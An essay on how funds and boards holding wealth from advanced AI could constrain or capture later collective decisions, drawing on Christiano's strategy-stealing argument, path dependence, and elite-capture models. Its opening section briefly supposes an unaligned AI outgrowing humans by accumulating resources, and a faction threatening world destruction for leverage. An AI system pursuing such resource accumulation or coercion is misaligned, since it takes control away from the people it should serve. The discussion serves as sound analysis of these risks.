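# How institutions that hold AI wealth may shape later decisions about its use

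## Gathering resources first and deciding their use later

Advanced AI may create a great deal of wealth before people agree on what it is for. One strategy is to have aligned AI systems, meaning systems that reliably do what their users want, gather money, computing power and other resources on people's behalf now. People would decide what to do with these resources later, when they know more and are less hurried. In the meantime, a trust, a charitable foundation, a company, a public fund or an organisation run by AI systems could hold the wealth until people settle its final use, meaning what they spend it on for its own sake rather than to gather or protect more.

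Gathering resources first and deciding their use later succeeds only if the people who decide later still have a real choice. The institution holding the resources might leave that choice open, narrow it, or make it for them. Only part of this problem is specific to AI, since trusts, religious endowments and oil funds have long held wealth for people who had no say in the founders' rules.

### Christiano's argument

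*The strategy-stealing assumption*, by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2019), considers a world in which unaligned AI, meaning AI with goals that people do not share, controls 1 per cent of resources and humans control the other 99 per cent. Humans might hope that, on average, at least 99 per cent of the universe's resources would then end up serving things they like. The AI might still outgrow them, because it could have a clear goal from the start, such as making paperclips, while humans disagree with one another and do not yet know what they will want in the long run.

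Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for Coalitions in Unit-Sum Games* gives the reason for thinking that the 99 per cent can keep its share. In Taylor's model, each of n players chooses an action and receives a non-negative share of some total, and the shares always add up to 1. The game is symmetric, so swapping two players along with their actions swaps their shares and changes nothing else. An unknown fact about the world, X, may affect which actions earn larger shares. Taylor proved that, for any whole number k above 1, a coalition with at least (k − 1)/k of the players can respond to everyone else's policies so that its expected share is at least (k − 1)/k, whatever X turns out to be.

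In the proof, the majority copies the minority. Let k be 100, and let the minority follow some policy, which may involve chance. The majority divides itself into 99 groups, each as large as the minority, and each group independently follows the minority's policy. The minority and the 99 groups are the same size and follow the same policy, so by symmetry each expects the same share. The shares add up to 1, so the minority expects one hundredth and the majority expects the rest. The majority needs no special knowledge of X, and it doesn't need to coordinate better than the minority, because each group only has to coordinate internally.

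This result gives the majority only a share in proportion to its size, and a commenter on Taylor's post pointed to games in which a coalition of nearly two thirds cannot get more than half. It also depends on conditions that may not hold in the real world. The majority must know the minority's policy well enough to copy it. Taylor noted that the best way to gain resources depends on an agent's situation, so the majority would have to copy a method for turning its own situation into a plan. Taylor left open how anyone would extract such a method from another agent's behaviour. The total amount of resources must also be fixed, whereas in one of Christiano's examples a group with 1 per cent of the power threatens to destroy the world unless it gets half, and the other 99 per cent cannot copy that threat.

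Taylor's players all want the same thing, shares. In Christiano's example, the AI wants paperclips and the humans want something they cannot yet name, so the proof needs a further premise to apply there. Christiano called this premise the strategy-stealing assumption, after a game theory technique in which one player uses a strategy that would have been open to the other. The assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI might use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size has a matching strategy that wins it a similar amount of flexible influence. The humans need not copy the unaligned AI, because their own aligned AI searches for plans equally well and wins the influence for them.

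"Flexible" means that humans can decide later what to do with the influence. If it were not flexible, people would have to choose their goal before competing for resources. They could deliberate while the unaligned AI grew, or commit early to a goal they might come to regret. Flexible influence spares them that choice, because money, energy and computing power are useful for almost any goal. In the discussion below the post, Christiano wrote that a natural plan for an aligned AI is to get into a good position and ask the user later. The user might tell the AI to make money and then keep the user in control of "that company and its profits". So even the simplest version of the plan includes a body that holds the resources, in this case a company.

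An arrangement for gathering resources first and deciding their use later might have to last a long time. The commenter Wei Dai worried that an AI gathering resources might use up things that humans later turned out to need. Dai set the worry aside because Christiano had elsewhere described the approach as an interim one that people would abandon before drawing on most of the universe's resources, "say within 1000 years".

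Christiano's post discusses eleven ways the assumption could fail, the most important being failure to align AI, and concludes that the assumption is still a good enough approximation to act on. Dai argued in the comments that people who use the phrase switch between the claim that humans can capture flexible influence and the stronger claim that capturing it leads to an acceptable outcome. The stronger claim also requires somebody to use the influence well.

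### What people would do with the time

Collective reflection is the process, short or long, by which people would work out what the wealth should finally serve. The best-known version is the "long reflection", which the philosopher Toby Ord described in *The Precipice* (2020) as the stage after humanity has made itself safe from existential catastrophe and before it sets out to realise its potential. The blog post *Reading List Preview* (2022) quotes passages from the book in which Ord writes that humanity would then have "room to breathe" and would seek a final answer to which future is best. If moral questions have no true answers, people would look for the view they would converge on under ideal reflection. If they would not converge even then, they would look for the best conciliation between the remaining views. Ord guessed that the work could be worth centuries or more.

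The philosopher William MacAskill developed the idea alongside Ord and imagined it on a larger scale. In interviews collected in MichaelA's *Quotes about the long reflection* (2020), he imagines perhaps 10 billion people debating for 10,000 years, or a period of a million years. He thinks society should lock in as little as possible during that time. AI systems could supply arguments, but people would make the judgments, at least at first; MacAskill called it reckless to tell an AI to work out what is right and then do it. In *Viatopia* (2026), an essay for the research group Forethought, he describes the long reflection as one form of a more general intermediate state, in which society is on track for a near-best future. Such a society would keep a wide variety of futures possible and organise its deliberations so that better arguments win over time. According to the EA Forum's *Long reflection*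 entry, critics such as Felix Stocker and Robin Hanson object that making humanity safe would already require many of the irreversible decisions that the reflection is meant to consider.

### Where the resources sit

Taylor and Christiano count resources. In Taylor's game, a share goes straight to a player, who can do anything with it. Outside the game, institutions with charters, managers and beneficiaries hold the wealth. A charter permits some uses and forbids others. Managers have careers and opinions, and beneficiaries plan their lives around their payments. Two funds of the same size, both under human control, can therefore give later generations very different amounts of choice, even though they count as equal resources.

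The same difficulty arises in MacAskill's essay, which lists both open options and stability as features of a good intermediate state, with enough stability that nobody can easily overturn the structures that keep options open. One way to reconcile the two is to fix the procedure for making decisions but leave the outcome open. *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, an interview summary, reports MacAskill's comparison with the US Constitutional Convention, which on this reading locked in a deliberative process with room for experiment rather than a particular outcome. This helps only to the extent that the procedure doesn't favor some outcomes over others, and few procedures are entirely neutral.

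Christiano conceded that some strategies do not consist of gathering resources and cannot be copied by people with other values. One example in the post is manoeuvring in a parliament with obscure rules to advance one set of values. If the rules favour those values, members with other values gain nothing by learning them. Christiano answered that strategy-stealing may work only at the level of whole groups, and that a group has to retain the option of setting up a different parliament that does not favour particular values. Even then, Christiano added, it is unclear whether strategy-stealing is possible.

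The concession reaches further than parliaments. People who pool resources without agreeing on a goal need some way to govern the pool, whereas AIs with explicit goals could simply write down a compromise between them. Christiano thought that humans had "OK solutions" here: they can divide the proceeds fairly, hold lotteries for control, let members vote to overrule certain uses, or rely on trusted parties. Each of these except a prompt division of the proceeds leaves a body in charge of undivided wealth for a while, and the option of replacing that body is then worth only as much as people's actual ability to use it. (Christiano also considered institutions that pursue agendas of their own, and judged them weaker than humans for now.)

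### Constraint and capture

A holding body can undermine a later decision in two ways, and a hypothetical fund shows how they differ. Suppose the fund holds 100 units and earns 4 units a year. Its founders want citizens to discuss its final use for thirty years before an assembly decides. Until then, a rule requires the fund to pay the 4 units to households each year. If the payments ever stop, the charter entitles households to compensation equal to ten years of payments.

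In year 30 the assembly holds an honest debate and a fair vote, and chooses a project that costs 80 units. It can't fund the project because spending the principal ends the payments, and the compensation for that takes 40 units, leaving only 60. Any other assembly would face the same limit. This is an example of constraint, where the holding body's rules, assets or dependants remove some options or raise their price, whoever decides.

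Another version of the example drops the compensation clause, so that all 100 units are available, and replaces the assembly with a board of nine that appoints its own successors. The board must carry out whatever conclusion the citizens reach, but it also judges when they have reached one. At the start, five members privately favour building settlements in space and four do not. One seat comes up each year, and the full board, including the departing member, votes on the replacement. If the majority always picks people who share its view, and they keep that view, all nine members will favour space settlement after nine years. In year 30 most citizens favour something else, and the board decides that the discussion needs more time. It declares the discussion closed in year 40, when opinion swings towards space settlement.

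The 100 units could pay for the same uses throughout, but the citizens lost control of the decision. This is capture, in which the holding body, or those who benefit from it, gains control over who decides or how the decision is made.

One way to tell constraint from capture is to imagine replacing all the deciders overnight with citizens drawn by lot. The new deciders would still have 60 units to spend in the first fund, but in the second they would have 100 and could spend them as they chose. Escaping a constraint often has a price, here 40 units, and people can ask whether their preferred use is worth it. Capture has no such price, because the people who would have to accept the bargain already control the decision. To remedy capture, someone outside the board, perhaps a court or a legislature, has to be able to remove them.

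A payout rule meant to limit how a fund uses its money can also give the recipients both the motive and the means to control its board. Suppose the second fund keeps its payout rule, and households put a tenth of their payments, 0.4 units a year, into getting friendly candidates onto the board. Over thirty years they spend 12 units to protect an income of 4 units a year, which is a good investment if it works.

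Some constraints are useful. A thirty-year ban on spending the principal restricts everyone alive during that time, but without it there might be no money left when the time comes to decide how to use it. Limits become a problem when they outlast the waiting period, or when nobody can lift them once they have served their purpose.

In a real fund the two are harder to separate, because nobody can swap the deciders overnight and watch what happens. Five questions get at the difference from the outside:

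1. Who holds the wealth? The legal owner, the managers and the people who receive the payments may be three different groups.
2. What was left open? Founders who postpone the choice of a final use have left far more open than founders who name the use and postpone only the spending.
3. What was fixed at the start? Payout rules and methods of appointment belong here, along with any assets that the body cannot easily sell.
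4. Who could change it? The formal power to amend a charter may lie with people who have no practical means of using it, or with the board itself.
5. What happened when someone tried? A rule that nobody has challenged may be strong or merely untested, so the attempts, including the failed ones, are the best evidence of whether later deciders had a choice.

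## Why institutions outlast the reasons for building them

The US Federal Reserve consists of twelve regional banks, whereas most countries have a single central bank. In *Why Are Institutions the 'Carriers of History'?*, the economic historian Paul David (1994) traces this structure to the Federal Reserve's 1913 founding law, which bankers in the main financial centres of the time helped to shape. The twelve banks remain even though the country's financial geography has since changed.

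A fund meant to hold wealth for thirty years could keep features that suited its founders but no one after them. Social scientists call this path dependence. Early events that could have gone differently shape later outcomes because something reinforces the first steps. Without that reinforcement, people who inherited a poor charter could write a better one. How much choice they have depends on what reinforces the existing charter and how strongly.

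### Rules and the groups that live by them

The economist Douglass North called institutions the rules of the game and organisations the groups that play under them. *Institutions* (North, 1991) includes both formal rules, such as constitutions and property rights, and informal ones, such as customs and codes of conduct. A holding body's charter is an institution in this sense, and so is a habit among its board members of never voting against the chair. The body's staff, the firms that invest its money and any association of people who receive its payments are organisations.

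Rules matter because of transaction costs, the costs of specifying what the parties are exchanging and enforcing their agreement. If these costs were zero, people would bargain their way to the arrangement with the highest total income, whatever rules they started from. But North and John Wallis estimated that transacting took up 25 per cent of US national product in 1870 and 45 per cent in 1970. North argued in *Economic Performance Through Time* (1994), his published Nobel lecture, that political bargains are even harder to enforce, because politicians trade promises for votes and voters have little means of holding them to those promises. He concluded that formal rules mostly serve whoever had the bargaining power to write them.

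In the hypothetical fund that owes households 40 units if their payments stop, citizens who wanted the 80-unit project could in principle buy out the households' claims for less than 80 units. But millions of households would have to accept the terms, and each gains by holding out for more. The clause protecting the payments may therefore survive even when a buyout would leave everyone better off.

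In *Institutions, Institutional Change and Economic Performance* (1990), North argued that societies get locked in to their rules partly because organisations grow up to exploit the opportunities the rules create, and then have an interest in keeping them. If the rules reward piracy, people will organise to get better at piracy. North's comparison of two kinds of market shows how this can happen without anyone acting in bad faith. In a North African bazaar, a trader profits by knowing more than the other side, so ambitious traders invest in contacts and haggling skills, and the bazaar stays as it was. At the medieval European fairs, a merchant could also profit by helping to set up a merchants' court or by persuading a prince to protect goods in return for revenue, and those investments gradually changed the rules.

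A holding body that pays its managers according to the size of the fund will attract people who are good at making funds grow, and few people around it will be paid to work out how to spend the money well. Founders can't solve this problem by keeping out organisations with a stake in the fund. North argued that political institutions are stable only when organisations with a stake in their continuation support them. A holding body needs such supporters to survive thirty years of attempts to take its money, but in year 30 the same supporters have reason to resist closing it.

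North's other reason is that people see their options through mental models, which they use to interpret what happens to them. They learn from experience, but their culture and earlier beliefs filter what they learn. After the sixteenth century, Spain's rulers knew that the country was declining and commissioned repeated appraisals, some of which proposed bizarre remedies. The newly independent Latin American states modelled their constitutions on that of the United States, but their federal schemes failed and they drifted back to centralised bureaucratic rule. North attributes the difference between the United States and Latin America to the informal habits and expectations that each had kept from colonial times. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two regions differed in many other ways.

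Organisations also filter information. David, drawing on the economist Kenneth Arrow, points out that every organisation develops a code for communicating, and that its members learn most about what that code can express. If a fund has reported its financial return every quarter for thirty years, its staff will notice small changes in return. But they may lack the words to discuss what the money is for, and may see any final use of it as a loss.

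### Increasing returns

David complained that North asserted that the past constrains institutions without explaining why. The most precise explanation comes from the economist Brian Arthur's work on technology. Under increasing returns, each step along a path makes the next one more attractive than switching to another path. The political scientist Paul Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, lists the four sources of increasing returns that Arthur identified. North had already argued that all four apply to institutions.

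- Large set-up costs: once people have paid to start something, carrying on costs less than starting again. A fund pays once for its lawyers, registrations and accounting systems, and a replacement would have to pay again.
- Learning effects: people get better at using what they already have. A fund's staff know how to work its rules, so even a better set of rules would begin at a disadvantage.
- Coordination effects: a thing becomes more useful as others adopt it. The economic history article *Path Dependence* gives the example of railway gauges, which are worth more to a railway when more of the lines it connects to use the same one. Banks, courts and tax offices may adapt their own procedures to a large fund in much the same way.
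- Adaptive expectations: people back whatever they expect others to back. Households that expect a fund's payments to continue may take out thirty-year mortgages on the strength of them, and will then vote for the payments to continue.

David adds that the parts of an organisation have to fit together. Changing how it recruits people may disrupt how it trains, pays and supervises them, so each generation prefers a small repair to a new design. David compares the result to the panda's thumb, an enlarged wrist bone that does a finger's job clumsily. Thirty years of sensible amendments could leave an institution that holds AI wealth with a similarly clumsy design that nobody chose.

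*On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) uses a model to show how increasing returns can override what people want. Two technologies, A and B, compete for users who arrive one at a time in random order. Half the users naturally prefer A and half prefer B. For example, users who prefer A might value it at 10 and B at 5, with the values reversed for those who prefer B, and each earlier adopter of a technology might add 1 to its value for everyone.

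At first, all users pick the technology they prefer, so one technology's lead over the other rises and falls as if by coin toss. But if A gets ahead by 6, the next user who prefers B gets 5 plus the number of A's adopters from choosing A, and 10 plus the number of B's adopters from choosing B. A is now better by 1, so this user and everyone afterwards choose it. With these numbers, it takes 36 arrivals on average for either technology to lead by 6. One technology is certain to take over, and the order in which users arrive determines which one.

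In the model, delay also makes reversal more expensive. When A's lead is 6, a subsidy of just over 1 is enough to get the next user who prefers B to choose it. At a lead of 20, the subsidy must exceed 15, and it rises by 1 with each new adopter. In a later version, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, Arthur (1989) finds that users' expectations about one another's choices can make the lock-in worse.

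A fund that makes grants during its waiting period could follow the same course. Each grant in a field pays for training and equipment that make the next grant there more productive. After enough grants, even board members who would have preferred another field reasonably vote for this one. Citizens who later want something else find that the alternatives have few trained people and little equipment.

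### The urn

The Pólya urn is a simpler mathematical model of the same process. An urn starts with one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this indefinitely. The chance of drawing red always equals the current share of red balls.

Early luck matters a great deal. The first draw moves the red share from a half to either two thirds or one third. If the urn later holds 1,000 balls, 750 of them red, another red ball raises the share only from 75 per cent to about 75.02 per cent. Every number of red draws in the first ten, from none to ten, is equally likely, so one colour takes at least eight of those draws about 55 per cent of the time. A fair coin gives a split that lopsided only about 11 per cent of the time.

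Suppose 8 of the first 10 draws are red. The urn then holds 9 red balls and 3 black ones. With this kind of feedback, the share of each colour settles down to a random limit that follows a beta distribution, as *Time-dependent balls and bins model with positive feedback* (2018) notes. At the start, every limit between 0 and 1 was equally likely. After the ten draws, the parameters of the distribution are 9 and 3, so the long-run red share has

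mean = 9/12 = 0.75

variance = (9 × 3)/(12² × 13) ≈ 0.0144

standard deviation ≈ 0.12.

After ten draws, the chance that black will end up with the larger share has dropped from 50 per cent to about 3 per cent. This sharp fall in the number of outcomes that remain likely is called lock-in, and it happened without a plan or any difference in quality between the colours.

Even so, black usually keeps a substantial share. Stronger feedback removes it. Suppose that with r red balls and b black balls the chance of adding a red one is

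r^p / (r^p + b^p).

If an urn holds 9 red and 3 black balls, the chance that the next ball added is red is 75 per cent in the ordinary urn, where p = 1, and 81/90, or 90 per cent, when p = 2. *Avoiding defeat in a balls-in-bins process with feedback* (Oliveira and Spencer, 2018) states that, in general, one colour eventually gets every new ball if p is above 1, so its share tends to 1, while both shares tend to a half if p is below 1.

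To see why, suppose each colour gains balls independently of the other, and a colour with n balls waits a random time, averaging 1/n^p, for its next one. The order in which the balls arrive then has the same probabilities as in the urn. With p = 2, the average waits add up to a finite number. Starting from 9 balls, red takes on average 1/81 + 1/100 + 1/121 + ..., or about 0.12 units of time, to collect infinitely many balls. Black, starting from 3, takes about 0.39. The two finishing times are random and almost surely differ, so one colour collects infinitely many balls while the other still has a finite number. With p = 1, the average waits add up to infinity, so neither colour finishes and both keep growing.

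The urn also shows why it matters how early people try to change course. In the ordinary urn, a colour with 2 of the first 5 balls has about a 31 per cent chance of ending up with the larger share. A colour with 40 of the first 100 balls also holds 40 per cent, but its chance is about 2 per cent. Oliveira and Spencer proved that, for any p above 1/2, the trailing colour's chance of taking a lasting lead falls exponentially with the number of balls already in the urn.

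No one can read p from a fund's charter, but the charter's rules affect how strong the feedback is. If groups of citizens choose board members in proportion to each group's size, a minority keeps some seats. The hypothetical board that fills its own vacancies loses its minority, so it might still have some dissenting members at a review in year 5 but would have none at a review in year 25.

### Why politics is stickier than markets

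Pierson brought these ideas into historical institutionalism, the school of political science that explains institutions by the order of events that produced them. Arthur's examples were mostly products that people can stop buying. Pierson argues that increasing returns are at least as common in politics and that their effects are often harder to reverse there.

Political action is usually collective. A worker with a bad boss can look for another job alone, while someone who wants a new party needs many other people to want it at the same time. People therefore tend to join what already exists. Theda Skocpol's research on American voluntary associations, which Pierson cites, found 58 that at some point since the 1830s had enrolled more than 1 per cent of the population, or half that for single-sex groups. Of the 40 founded before 1900, 19 stayed above the threshold for at least five decades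 and ten were still above it at the end of the twentieth century. Because the list leaves out associations that never grew large, it shows how long a large one can last while the society around it changes, but little about how long an ordinary one lasts. Citizens who want to redirect a holding body have to organise first, whereas its staff and recipients already have an organisation.

Politics also involves many binding rules. A law applies even to people who dislike it, and they often can't leave, so they learn skills and make plans that suit it. Each of these adaptations makes the law harder to change. A compulsory public fund would have this effect on everyone in the country, while a private foundation would have it mainly on its grantees and employees. People in authority can also use their power to add rules or rewrite existing ones in their own favour.

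Mistakes are harder to see in politics than in business. A firm can judge its decisions by prices and profits, whereas a policy may take decades to show results, and observers will disagree about what caused them. People then fit new evidence into the beliefs they already have. An institution that holds AI wealth is unusual because it can measure its financial return very well. That return shows how well the managers gather wealth, but not whether the wealth will eventually serve a good purpose.

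Politicians have little reason to correct a mistake once they see it. No rival legislature is waiting to take over a badly governed country's citizens, as a competitor might take a bad firm's customers. The downsides of reform come early, and the benefits often come after the next election. In 1981 an adviser urged David Stockman, Ronald Reagan's budget director, to deal with the long-term finances of Social Security. Stockman refused to spend political capital on a problem that would arrive in 2010, which he called "some other guy's problem." Founders also make rules hard to change because they expect their opponents to hold office one day. A charter that needs a three-quarters vote to amend makes it harder for a greedy government to take the wealth in year 10, but it makes it just as hard for a wiser public to improve the rules in year 30.

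Pierson acknowledges that a government can counter institutional persistence by ordering everybody to switch at once, as Britain did when it adopted the metric system. This can solve a coordination problem that a market might never solve. But metric conversion was relatively cheap, and people mainly needed to know that others would switch too. If a government closed a fund that pays every household, recipients would lose their payments even if they all switched together.

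### Was there a better path?

Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis (1995) thought that economists had greatly overstated the importance of path dependence. They distinguished three degrees. In first-degree path dependence, an early event settles the outcome, but the outcome is no worse than the alternatives, as when a country happens to drive on the left. In second-degree path dependence, people made the best choice they could with what they knew, but later learned that another would have been better and may regret their choice. In third-degree path dependence, people ended up with a worse outcome even though a better one was feasible and they could have known it.

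Liebowitz and Margolis argued that only the third degree is a failure that someone could have corrected, and that it is rare in markets because investors can profit by supporting a technology with better long-term prospects through its early losses. An article on FindLaw likewise defines lock-in as an inferior outcome where better alternatives exist, people know of them, and switching would not cost much. Many familiar examples may fail this test. Paul David made the QWERTY keyboard famous as a design that survived by accident, but Liebowitz and Margolis disputed the evidence that the rival Dvorak layout was better.

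Pierson gave two answers. First, a historian who wants to know why a country developed as it did cares about second-degree cases too, whether or not anyone could have done better. Second, the market remedy does not apply to institutions. Nobody can patent a constitution or buy shares in a better electoral system, and the capital markets on which Liebowitz and Margolis rely are themselves products of institutions. Both answers seem right, though neither shows that any particular institution is worse than a feasible replacement. The critics can still fairly demand that evidence from anyone who wants to abolish an old rule, because the rule may have lasted by working well.

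One difficulty with holding bodies was missing from this debate. Showing that a better path was available requires a standard of what is better, and people who gather resources first have deliberately put off agreeing on one. Suppose a fund can invest in orbital factories or farmland, and in year 1 everyone thinks the two equally good. Choosing the factories looks like harmless first-degree path dependence. But if thirty years of reflection convince people that farmland mattered much more, and the factories are hard to sell, that choice has left them much worse off. So until people have settled on a final use, it is safer to ask which options a decision closes than whether it leads to a worse outcome.

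### Evidence from Peru, and doubts about it

If the theory is right, institutions should sometimes leave traces long after they are abolished. Melissa Dell looked for such traces in *The Persistent Effects of Peru's Mining Mita* (2010). The mita was a labour draft that Spain imposed on parts of Peru and Bolivia from 1573 to 1812. More than 200 indigenous communities had to send a seventh of their adult men to the silver mines at Potosí and mercury mines at Huancavelica.

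The draft applied on only one side of a boundary, so Dell could use a regression discontinuity design, which compares places just inside a boundary with places just outside and assumes they would otherwise be alike. Dell focused on a stretch where the two sides had similar terrain and populations before the draft, and adjusted for location. Household consumption in the early 2000s was around 25 per cent lower in the districts once subject to the draft, and stunted growth among children was about 6 percentage points more common.

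The mita labour draft had ended almost two centuries earlier, so something else must have carried its effects forward. Drawing on historical records, Dell identifies land ownership and roads as likely channels. Spain had restricted haciendas (large estates) inside the mita area because they would have competed with the mines for workers. Estates grew up outside it, and their owners had secure titles and the influence to get roads built. The former mita districts ended up with fewer roads and more subsistence farmers. This fits North's account well, because the organisations that formed under the old rules outlived them, and so did the effects of their absence elsewhere. It also suggests that dissolving a holding body's fund on schedule would not remove the companies, roads and settlements that had grown up around it.

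Morgan Kelly has questioned whether the statistics in many economic studies of this kind are reliable. Neighbouring places tend to be alike, so a hundred districts may provide far less information than a hundred independent observations. In *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (2019), Kelly replaced the historical variable in more than two dozen published studies with random numbers that vary smoothly across the map. In many of the studies, these numbers explained the modern outcome at least as well as the real history did. A follow-up, *Understanding Persistence* (2020), found that simple controls for regional trends typically cut the estimated effects by more than half.

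Defenders of the research reply that the problem is worst in comparisons across whole continents, and that a good study does not rest on one correlation. Dell's study, for instance, compares near neighbours and uses records from the intervening centuries to trace how the effect was passed down. Kelly's second paper weakens the first reply, since studies with more sophisticated designs generally did no better in its checks than simple regressions. The documentary evidence is harder to explain as noise. The case that institutions can have effects for centuries is reasonably good, but the published effects are probably too large on average. They are also a poor guide to how often institutions have such lasting effects, because researchers tend to study the ones that seem to have had them.

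The theory explains why people stay on a path better than why they sometimes leave it, and North himself listed Spain's modern revival among the things he could not explain. Part of the answer is that institutions can also change gradually, through reinterpretations too small to count as a switch.

### Keeping trial and error open

North argued that long-run growth depends more on adaptive efficiency, the capacity of flexible institutions to survive shocks and adjust to new problems, than on allocative efficiency. Economists usually study allocative efficiency, which means getting the most from existing resources under existing rules. The jacket of a later book by North describes the institutions that an adaptively efficient society creates as productive, stable, fair, broadly accepted and flexible.

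In the 1990 book, North argues that nobody knows the right answer to a new problem in advance, so a society should let people try many answers and have ways of ending the ones that fail. Competition among firms does both, since firms try different approaches and those that fail go bankrupt. North adds that organisations learn faster when they compete harder, and that a monopoly has less reason to learn. A single fund holding most of a country's AI wealth would likewise have less reason to learn. Dividing the wealth among ten funds with different charters would let citizens compare them, but it would also create ten sets of staff and ten groups of recipients defending their payments.

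A single fund could still experiment. If the hypothetical fund of 100 units set aside one of its 4 units of yearly income for five-year trials, it could complete six rounds before the assembly meets in year 30. Citizens would then have seen some possible uses working on a small scale, and would know more than they could learn from debate alone. But every trial gives some people jobs or income, so by its fifth year it has supporters who want it to continue. The charter would have to set each trial's end date before it begins, and leave any decision to renew it to people who receive no income from it.

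North warned that adaptive efficiency has always taken a long time to develop, and that nobody knows how to create it quickly. This is a problem for anyone setting up an institution to hold AI wealth during a fast transition to advanced AI. The founders can copy the formal rules of an adaptable institution in a few weeks, but its members may take a generation to acquire the habit of admitting failure and closing down what doesn't work.

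## How control of wealth becomes control of decisions

Even if a charter gives citizens the final decision on how a fund spends its money, the fund may not spend it as they want. The charter's formal rules give citizens de jure power, but the people who manage a large fund or live off it usually have a lot of de facto power, which comes from money, organisation or force.

### Buying back lost power

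*Persistence of Power, Elites, and Institutions* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2008) models a contest between a small elite and a much larger group of citizens. In each period the country is either a democracy or not. Members of the elite decide how much to spend on de facto power, such as lobbying, bribes or armed men. Citizens can spend too. They also have a random amount of power that depends on how well they happen to organise and, in a democracy, a fixed formal advantage. The stronger side chooses the economic rules for the current period and the political system for the next. The elite wants rules that hold wages down, while citizens want a competitive labour market.

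In a hypothetical society of 1,000 citizens and an elite of five, low wages cost each citizen 0.5 units, or 500 in total. Inefficiency destroys 10 of those units, and the elite splits the other 490, or 98 each. If spending one more unit raises a side's chance of winning by 1 percentage point, the increase is worth about 0.98 units to a member of the elite and 0.005 to a citizen. Citizens therefore spend nothing, even though together they lose more than the elite gains.

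Members of the elite keep spending until the last unit is worth exactly what it costs. Let M be the number of members, e the power that each unit of spending buys, a the citizens' formal advantage in a democracy, and G the value of winning to one member. The elite's lead is its own power minus any formal advantage the citizens have, and f(lead) is the rate at which its chance of winning rises as the lead grows. If each member spends x_N outside democracy and x_D in a democracy, the first-order conditions are

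e × f(eM·x_N) × G = 1

e × f(eM·x_D − a) × G = 1.

So f must have the same value in both cases. Acemoglu and Robinson assume that f rises to a single peak and then falls. A member would never stop on the rising side, where the next unit buys more than the last one did, and on the falling side f takes each value only once. The two leads must therefore be equal, which gives

x_D = x_N + a/(eM).

With a formal advantage of 10, five elite members and e = 1, each member spends 10/5 = 2 more units in a democracy. Suppose each spends 4 outside democracy. The elite then has a lead of 20, and wins whenever the citizens' random power is no more than 20, say 70 per cent of the time. In a democracy each member spends 6, which gives the elite 30 units of power, and subtracting the citizens' 10 leaves the same lead of 20 and the same 70 per cent. (G is about 100 here, made up of 98 from low wages now and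 almost 2 from avoiding the extra spending that democracy would require next period.)

Acemoglu and Robinson call this result invariance. The citizens have gained a formal advantage, but the elite spends 10 extra units per period to offset it, so the citizens get the wages they want no more often than before. A somewhat larger reform can even backfire. If the formal advantage is 15, democracy costs each member of the elite 3 extra units per period instead of 2. Avoiding democracy is then worth slightly more, so the elite invests slightly more and wins slightly more often.

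In an extended version of the model, the elite needs a larger lead over citizens to overthrow a democracy than to dictate its economic rules. Democracy can therefore last a long time while the elite usually gets the rules it wants, which Acemoglu and Robinson call captured democracy. Under their assumptions, the elite gets its way more often in a democracy than outside one. Its members have an extra reason to spend on political power in a democracy, because they might also manage to end it, and this spending more than offsets the citizens' advantage. Citizens still prefer democracy if it provides enough of the public services they value.

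The elite's spending exactly offsets the power citizens gain from democracy only under assumptions that a reformer can try to break. Spending must buy as much power in a democracy as outside it, so if laws against bribery or intimidation were effective, the elite could make up only part of its loss. The offset is also partial if each further unit of influence costs more than the last, or if democracy changes citizens' power in a more complicated way than by adding a fixed amount. If citizens did not greatly outnumber the elite, they might invest in influence themselves. Finally, influence has to be worth buying. If citizens' formal advantage is so large that they would win even with the worst luck when the elite spends nothing, the elite may stop investing and democracy may become permanent. This outcome depends on what people expect, because the model can also have an equilibrium in which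 the elite keeps investing.

Acemoglu and Robinson's main historical example is the American South after the Civil War. Former slaves gained the vote, but landowners kept a low-wage plantation economy through intimidation, violence and restrictions on workers' movement, and later took the vote away. In England, by contrast, the Glorious Revolution of 1688 strengthened Parliament, and reforms also abolished trading monopolies, which removed some of the income the old elite might have used to regain power. These cases illustrate the model but hardly test it, because it was built with such cases in mind. Some of the cross-country studies they review find that democracies pay higher wages, while others find no systematic difference in policy between democracies and dictatorships.

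Still, the same logic applies to an institution that holds wealth. If a reform gives citizens three more seats on a fund's board, the firms that earn fees from the fund have a new reason to win over board members, and each firm has far more at stake than any one citizen. The firms can then capture the board even though its formal rules favour citizens. Cutting the fees may prevent this better than adding a fourth citizens' seat.

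### Changing what the rules do

People can sometimes change an outcome without winning an open contest. *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change* (James Mahoney and Kathleen Thelen, 2010) describes four ways institutions change without a revolution. Displacement replaces old rules with new ones. Layering adds new rules alongside the old. Drift leaves the rules unchanged while circumstances alter their effect. Conversion uses existing rules for a new purpose.

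In Mahoney and Thelen's account, which of these occurs depends on whether defenders of the existing arrangement can veto changes to it and on how much discretion people have in interpreting or enforcing the rules.

| | Little discretion | Much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong veto** | Layering | Drift |
| **Weak veto** | Displacement | Conversion |

A board that cannot repeal a rule can still weaken its effect by putting new money outside it. Suppose a fund's charter says that citizens decide how its 100 units are used, and that this clause cannot be amended without their consent. The board sets up a separate reserve under its own control and puts 5 units of new AI income into it each year. After twenty years the reserve is as large as the original fund, so the citizens control only half the money even though the board has followed the charter.

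Drift needs even less effort. If the charter allots 1 unit a year to public deliberation and the fund grows from 100 units to 1,000, deliberation falls from 1 per cent of the fund to 0.1 per cent. Anyone who prefers the smaller share only has to block an update. Similarly, Congress set the US federal minimum wage in dollars, so inflation lowers its value whenever Congress fails to act. Under this theory the wage should not drift, because a fixed dollar amount leaves almost no room for interpretation. Since it does, the table describes tendencies at best.

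Thelen's earlier book *How Institutions Evolve* (2004) has a good example of conversion. In 1897 the German government gave organisations of master craftsmen the power to regulate apprenticeships, partly to build up a conservative counterweight to the labour movement. The system outlasted that purpose. Industry and the unions reshaped it over the following decades, and unions became some of its strongest supporters.

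*Gradual institutional change* (2013), a blog post on the theory, quotes Mahoney and Thelen's claim that gradual change emerges in the "soft spots" between a rule and its interpretation or enforcement. For a holding body, the most dangerous soft spot is any clause about when reflection is finished, like the one that let the hypothetical board of nine wait until opinion suited it. Like North, Mahoney and Thelen think institutions need active supporters, so shifts in the balance of power bring change. If citizens win a good charter and then stop taking part, the people who work at the institution will interpret it.

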